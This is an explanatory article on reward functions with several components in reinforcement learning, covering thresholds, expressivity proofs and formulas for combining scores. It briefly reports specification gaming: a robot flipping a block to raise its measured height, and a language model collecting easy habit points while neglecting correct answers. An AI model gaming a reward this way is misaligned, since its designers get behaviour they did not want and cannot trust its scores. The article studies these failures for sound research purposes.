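# Reward functions with several components: encoding joint requirements, the conflicts between them, and the distance from the specified behaviour

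## Strategies, reward components and requirements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high reward. The reward is normally a single number, given after each action, that scores the result. But many tasks have more than one requirement. A parcel should be delivered quickly and gently, and a language model's answer should be correct and short. A designer can combine such requirements into one number or write a separate reward signal for each, so that the system receives a list of numbers. The second approach is called multi-objective reinforcement learning, or constrained reinforcement learning when some of the numbers have to stay above or below a fixed level.

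The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, the probability of starting in each state, and the probability of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state. A state describes the situation at one moment. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) uses a textbook case, the cart-pole, in which a cart slides along a track with a pole balanced on top. The state consists of four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and the speed at which that angle changes), and the action is the force that pushes the cart left or right.

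A strategy, called a "policy" in the literature, is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. It may prescribe one action for each state or give each action a probability. An episode is one run of a strategy from start to finish. In Berducci and Grosu's cart-pole task, an episode ends when the cart achieves its goal, breaks a safety rule or runs out of time. For a language model, one response counts as one episode.

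The rewards of an episode add up to its total reward. Most of the theory shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and about 0.005 if it arrives fifty steps later. With γ = 0.99, the same reward fifty steps away still counts as about 0.6. Designers often leave out the discount for tasks that stop after a set number of steps.

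The environment can be random, and sometimes the strategy is too, so one strategy can earn different total rewards in different episodes. A strategy's value is its expected total reward, which is the average over all the episodes it might produce, weighted by their probabilities. Learning is a search for the strategy with the highest value. If the reward is a single number (a scalar reward), then for any two strategies, either one has a higher value or their values are equal.

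### From one number to a list

A reward function can also return several numbers at each step. Each of these signals is a component, normally written for one requirement, and the list of them is the reward vector. Adding up the reward vectors of an episode, component by component and with the same discounting as for a single reward, gives a list of totals. The average of that list over episodes is the strategy's value vector, which has one entry per component.

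Having several reward components changes how strategies are compared. One strategy is better than another if its value is at least as high on every component and higher on at least one, and a strategy is Pareto-optimal if no other is better in this sense. But as Roijers and colleagues point out, one strategy can have the higher value on component i and the lower value on component j. The two value vectors alone then don't determine which strategy is better, and somebody has to supply more information about what matters.

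Requirements are one way of supplying it. A requirement is a condition that the behaviour must meet, such as a minimum score or the absence of a collision. To state it in terms of values, the designer sets a threshold on the matching component: the lowest value that counts as meeting the requirement. (The amount by which a value stays below its threshold is its shortfall.) The demand that all the listed requirements hold together is their conjunction. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, writes it in one line. For thresholds c₁ to c_d, a strategy is acceptable if

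V₁ ≥ c₁ and V₂ ≥ c₂ and … and V_d ≥ c_d,

where Vᵢ is its value on component i. A very high V₁ buys nothing here if V₂ misses its mark. Miura calls a strategy that passes "feasible". The word is just as useful for the thresholds themselves, which are feasible when at least one strategy reaches them all together.

Some requirements set a maximum instead of a minimum, for instance on fuel use or the number of accidents. Reversing the sign turns them into minimums, since a cost of at most 5 is a reward of at least −5.

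The target set contains all value vectors that reach every threshold. With two components, it is the region up and to the right of the point where a vertical line at the first threshold crosses a horizontal line at the second. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) generalizes this to any convex target set, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The system there observes a vector of measurements instead of a scalar reward, and its task is to bring the long-run measurements into the target set. Thresholds always produce a convex set, because the average of two vectors that both reach a threshold also reaches it. The paper also allows mixed strategies, which pick an ordinary strategy at random at the start of each episode.

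Miura distinguishes only between membership and non-membership of the target set. The more common formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, adds one further reward to maximise among the strategies that satisfy the constraints. As Roijers and colleagues describe, any strategy that meets all the constraints then ranks above any that misses at least one, however well the latter does on the rest.

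Meeting "all requirements together" can mean meeting them on average or within each episode, and the notation obscures this difference. Miura's thresholds apply to values, which are averages over episodes. Berducci and Grosu also judge single episodes, and count the task as accomplished in an episode only if every requirement holds in that episode.

### Turning a requirement into a component

Berducci and Grosu's version of the cart-pole has an obstacle hanging above the track, so the pole has to tip out of balance to pass underneath. They specify five requirements: the cart shall reach the target in bounded time, the pole shall never fall, the pole shall never hit the obstacle, the cart shall never leave the limits of the track, and the pole shall stay within a comfortably small angle as often as possible. The last requirement doesn't set a threshold for how often is enough, so the formal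 version treats it as satisfied in every episode, and an episode can fail only the other four.

The simplest kind of component is a yes/no check. For reaching the target, Berducci and Grosu give a reward of 1 for each safe step into a state that satisfies the target condition and 0 for every other step. The designer only has to recognise success, but a cart that stopped just short of the target gets the same zero as one that never moved.

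Measuring the size of a violation gives more detail than a yes/no check. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a speed limit of 45 km/h. Its rules score violations, so lower is better and a reward would reverse the sign. The naive rule gives 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. A better rule records how long the car was above the limit, and a third multiplies that time by the largest excess. If two cars each spend ten seconds above the limit, one peaking at 50 km/h and the other at 90, the first rule gives both a 1, the second gives both a 10, and the third gives them 50 and 450. Censi and colleagues want this detail because they assume that a car must sometimes break a rule to follow a more important one, and that it should then keep the violation as small as possible.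 For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid the impact still brakes.

The remaining common form is a penalty for each violation. Berducci and Grosu give each safety requirement a penalty of 1 when the system enters a state that violates it and 0 otherwise. The expected total must stay below a threshold that the user picks. In their set-up a violation ends the episode, so a run can incur the penalty only once, and the expected total is the probability of failure, discounted for how late the failure comes. With little discounting, a threshold of 0.05 allows roughly one run in twenty to fail. If a run continues after a violation, the total counts violations, and one run can contribute many. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, recommend counting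 violations of each safety constraint separately, alongside any overall total, and monitoring all the counts both in training and in use.

Self-driving cars give an idea of how long such a list can become. Berducci and Grosu say that a realistic driving application involves more than 200 requirements, and *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021), an earlier paper on the reward design they use, mentions more than 200 rules. Berducci and Grosu take the figure from Censi and colleagues, who were then engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Censi and colleagues estimated only that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, sorted into about a dozen groups by priority and including rare cases such as not scaring farm animals. Nobody had built a system with that many. The production code of nuTonomy's cars, which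 drove themselves within a limited operating domain, had about 15, and even 15 components make a value vector too long to take in at a glance.

### A courier robot with two scores

Two components are enough to show most of what can happen. For example, a courier robot could treat each delivery as one episode and receive two scores at the end, one for speed and one for care, each from 0 to 10 and with no discounting. If the requirements are a score of at least 3 on each, the target set is every pair of scores that meets both.

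The robot has three basic strategies. Fast drives at full speed and ignores bumps, Careful drives very slowly, and Middling does a little of both. Each strategy's scores stay the same from one delivery to the next. The robot can also use a mixed strategy, such as flipping a fair coin before it sets out and following Fast on heads and Careful on tails.

| Strategy | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
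| Careful | 0 | 10 |
| Middling | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between Fast and Careful | 5 on average | 5 on average |
| *Threshold* | *3* | *3* |

The coin flip picks each strategy with probability ½, so its expected score is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 for speed, and likewise for care. Its value vector is therefore (5, 5), though any single delivery scores either (10, 0) or (0, 10). The ideal point combines the best score on each component taken separately, so it is (10, 10).

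### Wish, requirement and reward

"The goal" of such a robot can mean three things: what people want from it, the requirements somebody wrote down, or the reward that encodes those requirements. In some settings the three nearly coincide. A game, as Miura notes, comes with a score, and players mostly want a high one. Elsewhere a designer has to create the reward, and something can be lost when people's wishes are written down as requirements and again when those requirements are encoded as a reward.

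Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the gap with a robot that moves a mug. The designer wants the robot to move the mug to a new place within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. Rudner and Toner call this the ideal specification. The design specification is what the designer builds into the system, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises slowness and a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot does once it is running. Their design specification covers both the written requirements and the reward, but separating the two helps to locate a mistake, because an unwritten requirement needs a different repair from one that was written down but encoded badly.

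The list often omits requirements, and safety is frequently among them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that in many real systems the operator or product manager takes the safety constraints for granted and never specifies them. Changing the thresholds on the existing components cannot restore a requirement that has no component.

Even a plain sentence is harder to translate correctly than it looks. The cart-pole's first requirement, in words, is that the cart shall *reach* the target. Berducci and Grosu's formal language has one operator for reaching a condition at some point in the episode and another for reaching it and holding it until the end. They use the second for this requirement, and their reward of 1 per step at the target also favours a cart that gets there and stays. That may well be what they intended, but the English sentence would also allow a cart that touches the target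 and rolls on.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a Lego-stacking task in which the loss was much larger. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, but they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the robot was not touching the block. The robot learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller description would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top face of the blue block. The task therefore had at least three requirements that had to be met together, and the reward had a component for only one of them.

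The courier example has the same layers. Customers want their parcels delivered quickly and undamaged, and everyone on the pavement wants to avoid injury. The written requirements set a threshold of 3 for each of the two scores. The reward is whatever instrument produces those scores. If a shock sensor inside the parcel produced the care score, a robot that clipped a pedestrian without jolting its load would still score 10 for care.

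## What several rewards can express that one cannot

A designer can try to combine several requirements into a single number. This works for many tasks, but researchers disagree about whether it always does. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward.

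Sutton later co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which argued more broadly that the abilities people associate with intelligence, such as perception and language, can arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. A footnote separates this claim from the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals a reward can represent, not the abilities that develop in pursuing them. But the argument relies on a scalar reward being able to represent a wide variety of goals, and the examples listed include weighted combinations of objectives. Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a formulation for special cases and expect a solution to the general problem to cover those cases too.

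Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a weighted sum cannot reach every reasonable compromise. For the courier robot, if speed has weight w and care has weight 1 − w, Middling scores 4 for every w, while the better of Fast and Careful always scores at least 5. No weights make Middling the best strategy, although it is the only one that meets both requirements on every delivery. Vamplew and colleagues add that some preferences have no scalar form. An example is a strict order of priority, in which the second component matters only when two strategies tie on the first.

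They also reverse the argument about generality. A method that handles lists of rewards also handles single rewards, because a list can have length one, but a method for single rewards doesn't necessarily handle lists. Their evidence from biology is less convincing. They say that pain and hunger could not share one reward signal because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. But a single reward can depend on the animal's condition, so it could penalise pain at once and hunger only when food reserves run low.

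### Two states and two actions

The dispute is easier to settle in a world small enough that every strategy can be listed. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task can be a set of acceptable strategies. Bob may learn any of these but no others, so her reward must make every acceptable strategy optimal and every other strategy worse. Alice can use only Markov rewards, which depend on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, but not on anything earlier. Most reinforcement learning uses such rewards.

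The main example has two states and two actions, A and B. A strategy is written as two letters, so AB takes action A in the first state and B in the second. Alice accepts the strategies that use a different action in each state, AB and BA, and forbids AA and BB.

In the simplest version, the system starts in the first state and alternates between the two, whichever action it takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the visits to the first state count for 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … ≈ 5.26, and the visits to the second count for 0.9 + 0.729 + 0.590 + … ≈ 4.74. The value of a strategy is 5.26 times the reward for its action in the first state, plus 4.74 times the reward for its action in the second. Between them, AB and BA use each combination of state and action exactly once, and so do AA and BB. Whatever rewards Alice picks, it follows that

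V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB).

Suppose that AB and BA are both optimal, with value M. The left side is then 2M, so the values of the forbidden strategies, AA and BB, must also add up to 2M. Neither can be above M, so both are exactly M and therefore also optimal. Alice can't have even the weaker requirement that AB and BA score higher than AA and BB, without having to be equally good, because the left side would then have to be larger than the right.

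Abel and colleagues explain the failure more generally. Under a Markov reward, whether an action is optimal in one state cannot depend on which optimal action the system chooses in another. They report that changing the discount factor or the transitions between the states does not make the example expressible. The same problem arises with an ordinary instruction such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four strategies satisfy it (always left, always right, always up and always down), and no Markov reward ranks those four above all others.

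Such cases are not rare among random tasks. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable strategies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether a suitable reward existed. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had none. Failures became more common as the acceptable strategies differed more from one another, though the researchers warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose. Random sets also do not resemble the tasks that people write down, so the experiment does not show how often a real designer would run into the problem.

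Abel and colleagues' algorithm finds a suitable scalar reward in polynomial time when one exists. They tested one such reward on a textbook grid with a goal and a fire, where the system sometimes slips sideways. The two acceptable strategies were extremely cautious near the fire. A standard learning method quickly learned one of them from the computed reward, but learned slightly different behaviour from the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. However, the algorithm needs a full description of the environment. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both.

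The impossibility can also be avoided by including the system's previous action in the state, so that a reward can penalise every change of direction. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on excluding such memory. They exclude it because Markov rewards are standard and because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning from them becomes impractical. Silver and colleagues, by contrast, define an environment whose signals may depend on everything that has happened so far. The two-state example therefore refutes the reward hypothesis for rewards that depend only on the given states and actions, but not a looser version that lets rewards depend on history.

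### Two thresholds on the same count

Miura solves Alice's problem with two components. Action A earns the reward vector (0, 0) in either state, and action B earns (1, −1). The thresholds are 2 on the first component and −8 on the second. With alternating states and a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

| Strategy | Component 1 | Component 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 0 | misses the first threshold |
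| AB | 4.74 | −4.74 | meets both |
| BA | 5.26 | −5.26 | meets both |
| BB | 10 | −10 | misses the second threshold |

BB has the highest value on the first component, and AA has the highest on the second. Both are forbidden, so a system that maximised either component would learn a strategy Alice wants to avoid. Weighting the components doesn't help, because any weighted sum of the two is a multiple of the first, so it ranks BB highest, ranks AA highest, or ties all four strategies.

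The second component is the first with its sign reversed. Both measure the discounted number of times the system takes action B, and the thresholds together require that number to be at least 2 and at most 8. One measurement would have been enough if Alice could have set both a floor and a ceiling for it, but maximisation doesn't allow that because a higher total is always better. Many everyday requirements have both a floor and a ceiling. For example, a room should be warm but not hot, and an answer should be long enough to be useful and short enough to read.

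### Each threshold is a flat cut

To find out which sets of strategies such lists can describe, Miura represents each strategy by its discounted visits to each state-action pair. These are the sum, over all steps starting from t = 0, of γᵗ times the probability that the system is in that state and chooses that action at step t. Strategy AB, for example, has 5.26 discounted visits to "first state, action A", 4.74 to "second state, action B", and none to the other two pairs.

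This turns a strategy into a point, with one coordinate for each combination. Its value on a component is the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by the matching reward. The points that reach a threshold on that component therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Each component adds one such boundary, and the points that meet all the thresholds are those on the right side of every boundary. These points form a convex region, and the target set is also convex.

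Two coordinates are enough to describe each strategy in Alice's task: the visits to action B in the first state and the visits to action B in the second. The four strategies are the corners of a rectangle 5.26 wide and 4.74 high, with AA at the bottom left, BB at the top right, and the two acceptable strategies at the other corners. A single straight cut cannot separate two opposite corners from the other two. Miura's two thresholds make two parallel, slanted cuts, one removing AA and the other removing BB.

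Miura shows in Proposition 1 that a list of components and thresholds can admit every acceptable strategy and reject every forbidden one exactly when no forbidden strategy lies in the convex hull of the acceptable ones, which is the smallest convex region containing all their points. One cut for each forbidden strategy is always enough, because a single cut can separate any point outside the hull from it. Often fewer are enough. If BB were the only acceptable strategy, one cut across its corner would remove the other three.

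Proposition 2 covers a single component with a single threshold, which is enough exactly when the hulls of the acceptable and forbidden strategies don't overlap. In Alice's task, the hulls are the two diagonals of the rectangle, which cross in the middle.

With only one component, a threshold can still express requirements that maximisation cannot. Suppose that Alice accepts AA, AB and BA and forbids only BB. A reward of 1 for each use of action A gives AA, AB and BA values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and gives BB a value of 0, so a threshold of 4 separates the acceptable strategies from BB. But no reward makes all three acceptable strategies optimal and BB worse. The earlier equation gives V(BB) = V(AB) + V(BA) − V(AA), so if the three acceptable strategies have equal values, BB has that value too.

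Corollary 1 is about deterministic strategies, which always take the same action in the same state. Their points are corners of the region that contains all strategies, and a corner never lies between other points in the region. For any set of deterministic strategies, some list of components and thresholds can therefore single out that set. The one exception is when an acceptable strategy and a forbidden one have identical visits, which happens if they differ only in a state the system never reaches.

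The method cannot always exclude strategies that choose at random, because they can lie between acceptable ones. For example, a strategy that picks A or B with equal probability at every step has its point at the centre of the rectangle, halfway between AB and BA. Alice may well want to forbid it, since half the time it takes the same action twice in a row. But any convex region that contains AB and BA also contains the point halfway between them, so she cannot exclude the random strategy and keep the two she likes, however many components she adds.

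The problem is clearer with mixed strategies. A coin flip between AB and BA at the start of each episode always produces acceptable behaviour, and a coin flip between AA and BB never does. But the two mixtures have the same average visits, and therefore the same value under every Markov reward. Alice would have to inspect individual episodes to tell them apart.

These results concern what is possible in principle. Miura doesn't provide an algorithm for checking the conditions or finding the components, and the guaranteed number of cuts can be very large. An environment with ten states and two actions has 1,024 deterministic strategies. A designer seldom begins with a list of the acceptable ones.

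### Which rankings a single reward can reproduce

Training seldom finds an optimal strategy in a complex environment, so a reward also has to rank imperfect strategies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore define a task as a complete ranking of all strategies, based on their value vectors. Their Theorem 1 shows that if any scalar Markov reward produces the ranking, a weighted sum of the components does too. So a designer who has ruled out every weighted sum doesn't need to try other scalar Markov rewards.

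The proof uses the same geometry. A strategy's value under a scalar reward is a linear function of its visits, and so is its value under each component. If the ranking depends only on the component values, two strategies with the same component values must have the same scalar value. Skalse and Abate show that this is possible only if the scalar value is a weighted sum of the component values. They compare the theorem to John Harsanyi's 1955 proof in welfare economics that, under a few assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

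The theorem excludes several natural ways of treating a list of requirements. Skalse and Abate work through four of them, and find that a scalar reward can reproduce each one only in degenerate cases:

| Ranking | How it compares two strategies | When a scalar reward can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst component | by the lowest value in each value vector | one component is the lowest for every strategy |
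| Threshold-counting | by the number of thresholds reached | no threshold separates any strategy from any other |
| Constrained | by the first component up to its threshold, and beyond that by the second | both components rank strategies identically, or no strategy gets above the threshold, or none falls below it |
| Priority | by the first component, and by the next only if the first is tied | every component that affects the ranking has the same order or the exact reverse |

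If the courier robot's options are ranked by their lowest component value, Fast and Careful tie at 0, and the coin flip between them ranks above both at 5. In a weighted sum, the coin flip's value is the average of the other two, so if Fast and Careful tie, the coin flip ties with them.

A defender of scalar rewards can answer that the worst-component ranking is at fault. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed four axioms for consistent choice under uncertainty. One of them, independence, implies that a person who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between either option and a coin flip between them. The ranking breaks this rule, and Miura notes that a set of acceptable strategies can break it too. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bowling, Martin and colleagues showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that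 a Markov reward can capture a set of preferences exactly when they obey the four axioms and a fifth. Scalar rewards therefore cannot express goals that a person cannot compare or measure on a common scale.

The defender has a point about the courier. The coin flip has good averages, but every delivery misses a threshold, so a customer has no reason to prefer it to Fast or Careful. If each delivery must meet both requirements, a single reward can express this by giving the robot 1 at the end of a delivery that scores at least 3 on both components, and 0 otherwise. Middling then has a value of 1 and the other three strategies have a value of 0. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns rankings of average scores, while the new reward depends on both scores of the same delivery. In a longer task, the state would need to include a running record of each score for such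 a reward to remain Markov.

But the defence works less well when a requirement does concern an average. For example, a city might cap a fleet's average emissions and ask for the fastest service within that cap. That is a constrained ranking, and wanting it isn't obviously irrational.

Skalse and Abate also dispute Silver and colleagues' claim that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse preferences. A cautious person might prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a curved function to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a discount factor of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can reproduce the curved function over all conceivable episodes. As with Abel and colleagues' example, the proof doesn't apply to rewards that depend on history. The result can also fail in an environment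 where many of those episodes are impossible.

### If the designer wants only one strategy

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single reward can make any deterministic strategy optimal. The designer gives a reward of 0 for the action that the strategy prescribes in each state and −1 for every other action. Someone could object that this is all a reward has to do, since a robot follows only one strategy in the end. Skalse and Abate say that defining a task this way makes the question of whether one reward can express it rather trivial.

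However, a designer who could write this reward would already know the right action in every state and would have little need for learning. The reward can also rank the strategies below the optimum wrongly. Suppose that Alice picks AB and rewards it in this way. With the same discounting as before, AB has a value of 0, AA has −4.74, BB has −5.26 and BA has −10. The two forbidden strategies, AA and BB, rank above BA, which Alice likes just as much as AB. A system that starts from BA and changes its action in one state at a time will move to a forbidden strategy first, and it may stay there if training ends early.

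The objection also does not cover strategies that need randomness. Skalse and Abate point out that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal strategy. If all three moves are optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare seventeen ways of stating an objective, including scalar rewards and lists of rewards. For each ordered pair, they prove whether the first can express every ranking of strategies that the second can.

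Subramani and colleagues compare meeting requirements on average with meeting them within each episode. A designer can average each component over episodes and then combine the averages, which expresses requirements on average, or combine the component totals of each episode into a score and then average the scores, which expresses requirements within each episode. When the totals are combined first, extra components add nothing in principle, because a designer can choose a single reward that gives every possible episode a different total. The total then identifies the episode, and a suitable function can assign it any score. But that function may give very different scores to totals that are almost equal, and they warn that results of this kind may have little practical significance.

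If the averaging comes first and there are enough components, a function of the value vector can express any objective that depends on a strategy's visits. For example, it can express that some event should happen in at least half of all episodes and that anything beyond half makes no difference. No function that scores episodes one at a time can do this, because it would favour making the event as frequent as possible. The construction needs one component for each combination of a state, an action and a next state, which means 8 for Alice's two-state world and 10 million for an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions. Priority rankings can express still more, and some of them don't correspond to any assignment of numbers to strategies.

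Subramani and colleagues show that linear temporal logic and reward machines can each express a ranking that the other cannot. Linear temporal logic describes episodes with operators such as "always" and "eventually", so it can state many requirements almost as people would phrase them. But a formula can only be true or false of an episode, so in an environment without randomness it cannot put three deterministic strategies in a strict order, which a scalar reward can easily do. Reward machines add a small memory to a Markov reward, so the reward can depend on what happened earlier.

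They find no formalism that is best overall. The most expressive formalisms can express everything the less expressive ones can, but they suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive ones in general, though they didn't study how hard each formalism is to optimise. They also considered only strategies that choose actions from the current state. Vamplew and colleagues mention one drawback of reward vectors, which is that a game between several systems may have no Nash equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A Nash equilibrium always exists in the standard kind of game with scalar payoffs.

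### Inspecting the signals and changing the trade-off

Separate signals are useful even when a weighted sum can express the task. If the courier company gives speed and care weights of ½ each, then Fast, Careful and the coin flip all score 5. An operator needs the two separate scores to tell whether the robot is damaging parcels or delivering them late. This is mainly a reason to log both components, which the company could do while still training the robot on the weighted sum.

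Vamplew and colleagues observe that a system with access to the whole reward vector can learn about every component during training, including those that currently have little weight. It can follow the best strategy for its current goal while learning what would be best for other goals, so it can adapt almost at once if the trade-off later changes. A system that has received only the combined number has no record of how each component contributed to it.

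Suppose the courier company wins a contract to deliver glassware and now needs a care score of at least 8, at any speed. A robot that has stored the value vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) can switch to Careful before its next delivery. If it has stored only the equally weighted scores 5, 5 and 4, it cannot distinguish Fast from Careful and has to go back to trial and error while delivering glass.

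## Ways to combine scores so that every requirement counts

Most learning algorithms need a single number to increase, so a designer with several components usually combines them before training. The choice of formula fixes what "all requirements met" means in practice. Five readings are common: a weighted sum, a product, the lowest score (the minimum), the number of thresholds reached, and an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if every threshold is reached and 0 otherwise. (Strict priorities and constraints rank strategies too, but they treat the components unequally.)

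With equal weights and thresholds of 3, the courier robot's three basic strategies score as follows:

| Formula | Fast (10, 0) | Careful (0, 10) | Middling (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Thresholds reached | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the weighted sum ranks Middling last. The other four methods agree on this small table, but they differ in how far a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another, and in how much reward a learner can get before it meets every requirement.

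### How far one score can make up for another

A weighted sum puts no limit on how far a gain on one component can make up for a loss on another. With equal weights, an extra point of speed cancels a lost point of care, however low the care score already is. The advantage is that a gain on any component raises the reward, so the learner always has an incentive to improve.

A model trained on a sum of scores may work towards the easiest points. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training a language model to use tools, describes a reward that added points for a correct answer to points for good working habits, such as grounding the answer and avoiding redundant steps. The model earned the grounding points whether or not its answer was correct, and the habits were often easier to learn than correctness, so it could neglect correctness. The sum produced better behaviour than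 a reward for correctness alone, but the developers criticised it for not requiring the model to have all the qualities it rewarded.

If any score is zero, the product is zero. Above zero, scores can still compensate for each other, because doubling one cancels halving another. A courier strategy that scored 9 for speed and 2 for care would have a product of 18, higher than Middling's 16, despite missing the care threshold. The learning signal is also uneven. For Fast, one more point of care raises the product from 0 to 10, while one more point of speed leaves it at 0. A robot that scores 0 on both components gains nothing from improving only one. The scores also have to be non-negative, since two negative scores multiply to a positive product.

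*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) ranks the items that a recommender system shows together. It combines scores with a weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Before combining them, it rescales each score so that the worst candidate in a group gets 0 and the best gets about 1, then raises the lowest values to a small positive floor so that one bad score cannot reduce the whole reward to zero. The paper notes that this formula is sensitive to a low score on any objective but does not guarantee improvement on every one. The rescaling also has a drawback for absolute requirements, because if every candidate in a group were unsafe, the least unsafe one would still score about 1 for safety.

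*FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write emotionally supportive replies to people, using images of them as well as their text. Each reply gets five scores between 0 and 1. Three measure how well the model understood the image, the person's emotion and the situation, and the other two measure its choice of support strategy and the final reply. The reward is the average of the first three scores, multiplied by each of the other two. A reply with perfect scores for understanding, 0 for strategy and 0.8 for the final reply gets a reward of 0, whereas a plain average of the five scores would give it 0.76.

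Ren and colleagues chose not to multiply all five scores because that would make training too sensitive to noise. The image score, for example, is a yes/no check by another model, so one mistaken "no" would reduce the whole reward to zero. In the average, it removes at most a third of one factor. They describe the formula as an empirically motivated choice, because putting scores on the same range doesn't give them the same meaning. They report that their system won 80% of comparisons with its predecessor, but it also assigned credit to individual words in a new way, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

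With the minimum, a high score on one component cannot make up for a low score on another. The minimum also directs all the effort to the weakest component, which is useful until two components tie. From (4, 4), the robot gains nothing unless it improves speed and care together. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar function, the Tchebycheff function, that avoids this problem. It penalises the largest weighted distance from an optimistic reference point, such as the ideal point, and adds a tiny fraction of all the weighted distances, so improving a stronger component still helps slightly. Robustness scores in temporal logic, which measure how clearly an episode satisfies a formula, also treat "and" as a minimum.

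A minimum needs scores on a common scale. If the courier company measured speed from 0 to 100 and care from 0 to 10, speed would rarely be the lower number. The minimum is also vulnerable to scoring errors. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared ways of combining the scores for individual steps to pick the best of several solutions to a mathematics problem. The plain average did slightly better than the minimum, even though one wrong step invalidates a proof, and the maximum did badly, as expected. The researchers adopted the minimum anyway, on the principle that a chain is as strong as its weakest link. Scoring errors may explain the average's lead, because in a correct solution with twenty steps, the minimum is the score of whichever step the scorer underrated most, while an average evens out such errors.

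When the reward is the number of requirements whose scores reach their thresholds, a very high score earns no extra credit, but meeting one requirement can still make up for missing another. A self-driving car that meets four of five requirements scores 4 whether it arrives late or hits a pedestrian. The count also changes only when a score crosses its threshold, so it stays the same if the courier's care score rises from 0 to 2.9, still below its threshold.

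The all-or-nothing reward encodes the joint requirement most literally, but it is also the hardest to learn from. If an untrained system meets each of five requirements in one episode out of ten, independently of the others, it will meet all five in about one episode out of 100,000 and receive a reward of 0 in all the others. The average of this reward over episodes is still useful, even for a system trained on something else, because it is the share of episodes in which every requirement is met, called the joint satisfaction rate.

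### Averaging first or combining first

Whether the requirements concern averages or single episodes determines when to apply the formula: after averaging or before. For a strategy whose scores never vary, such as Middling, the order makes no difference. For the coin flip between Fast and Careful, it usually does:

| Formula | Middling | Coin flip, averaging first | Coin flip, combining first |
|---|---|---|---|
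| Weighted sum | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Product | 16 | 25 | 0 |
| Minimum | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Thresholds reached | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The coin flip scores higher than Middling on the minimum of the averages, by 5 to 4. On the average of the minimum it scores 0 to Middling's 4, because each delivery under the coin flip has a 0 for either speed or care.

The literature calls the two criteria SER and ESR. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, expand these as "scalarised expected returns" and "expected scalarised returns". If R is the list of total rewards from an episode, u is the combining formula and E is the average over episodes, then

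SER = u(E[R]) and ESR = E[u(R)].

The two are always equal for a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

The right criterion depends on who experiences the episodes. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, SER suits a commuter whose employer is flexible, because being early on some days makes up for being late on others and only the averages matter. If the employer fines every late arrival, ESR is better because each journey has to succeed. Medical treatment is a clearer case for ESR. Roijers and colleagues point out that a system could give one patient strong symptom relief with severe side effects and the next patient neither. The averages might look excellent, but both patients would probably consider their own treatment poor.

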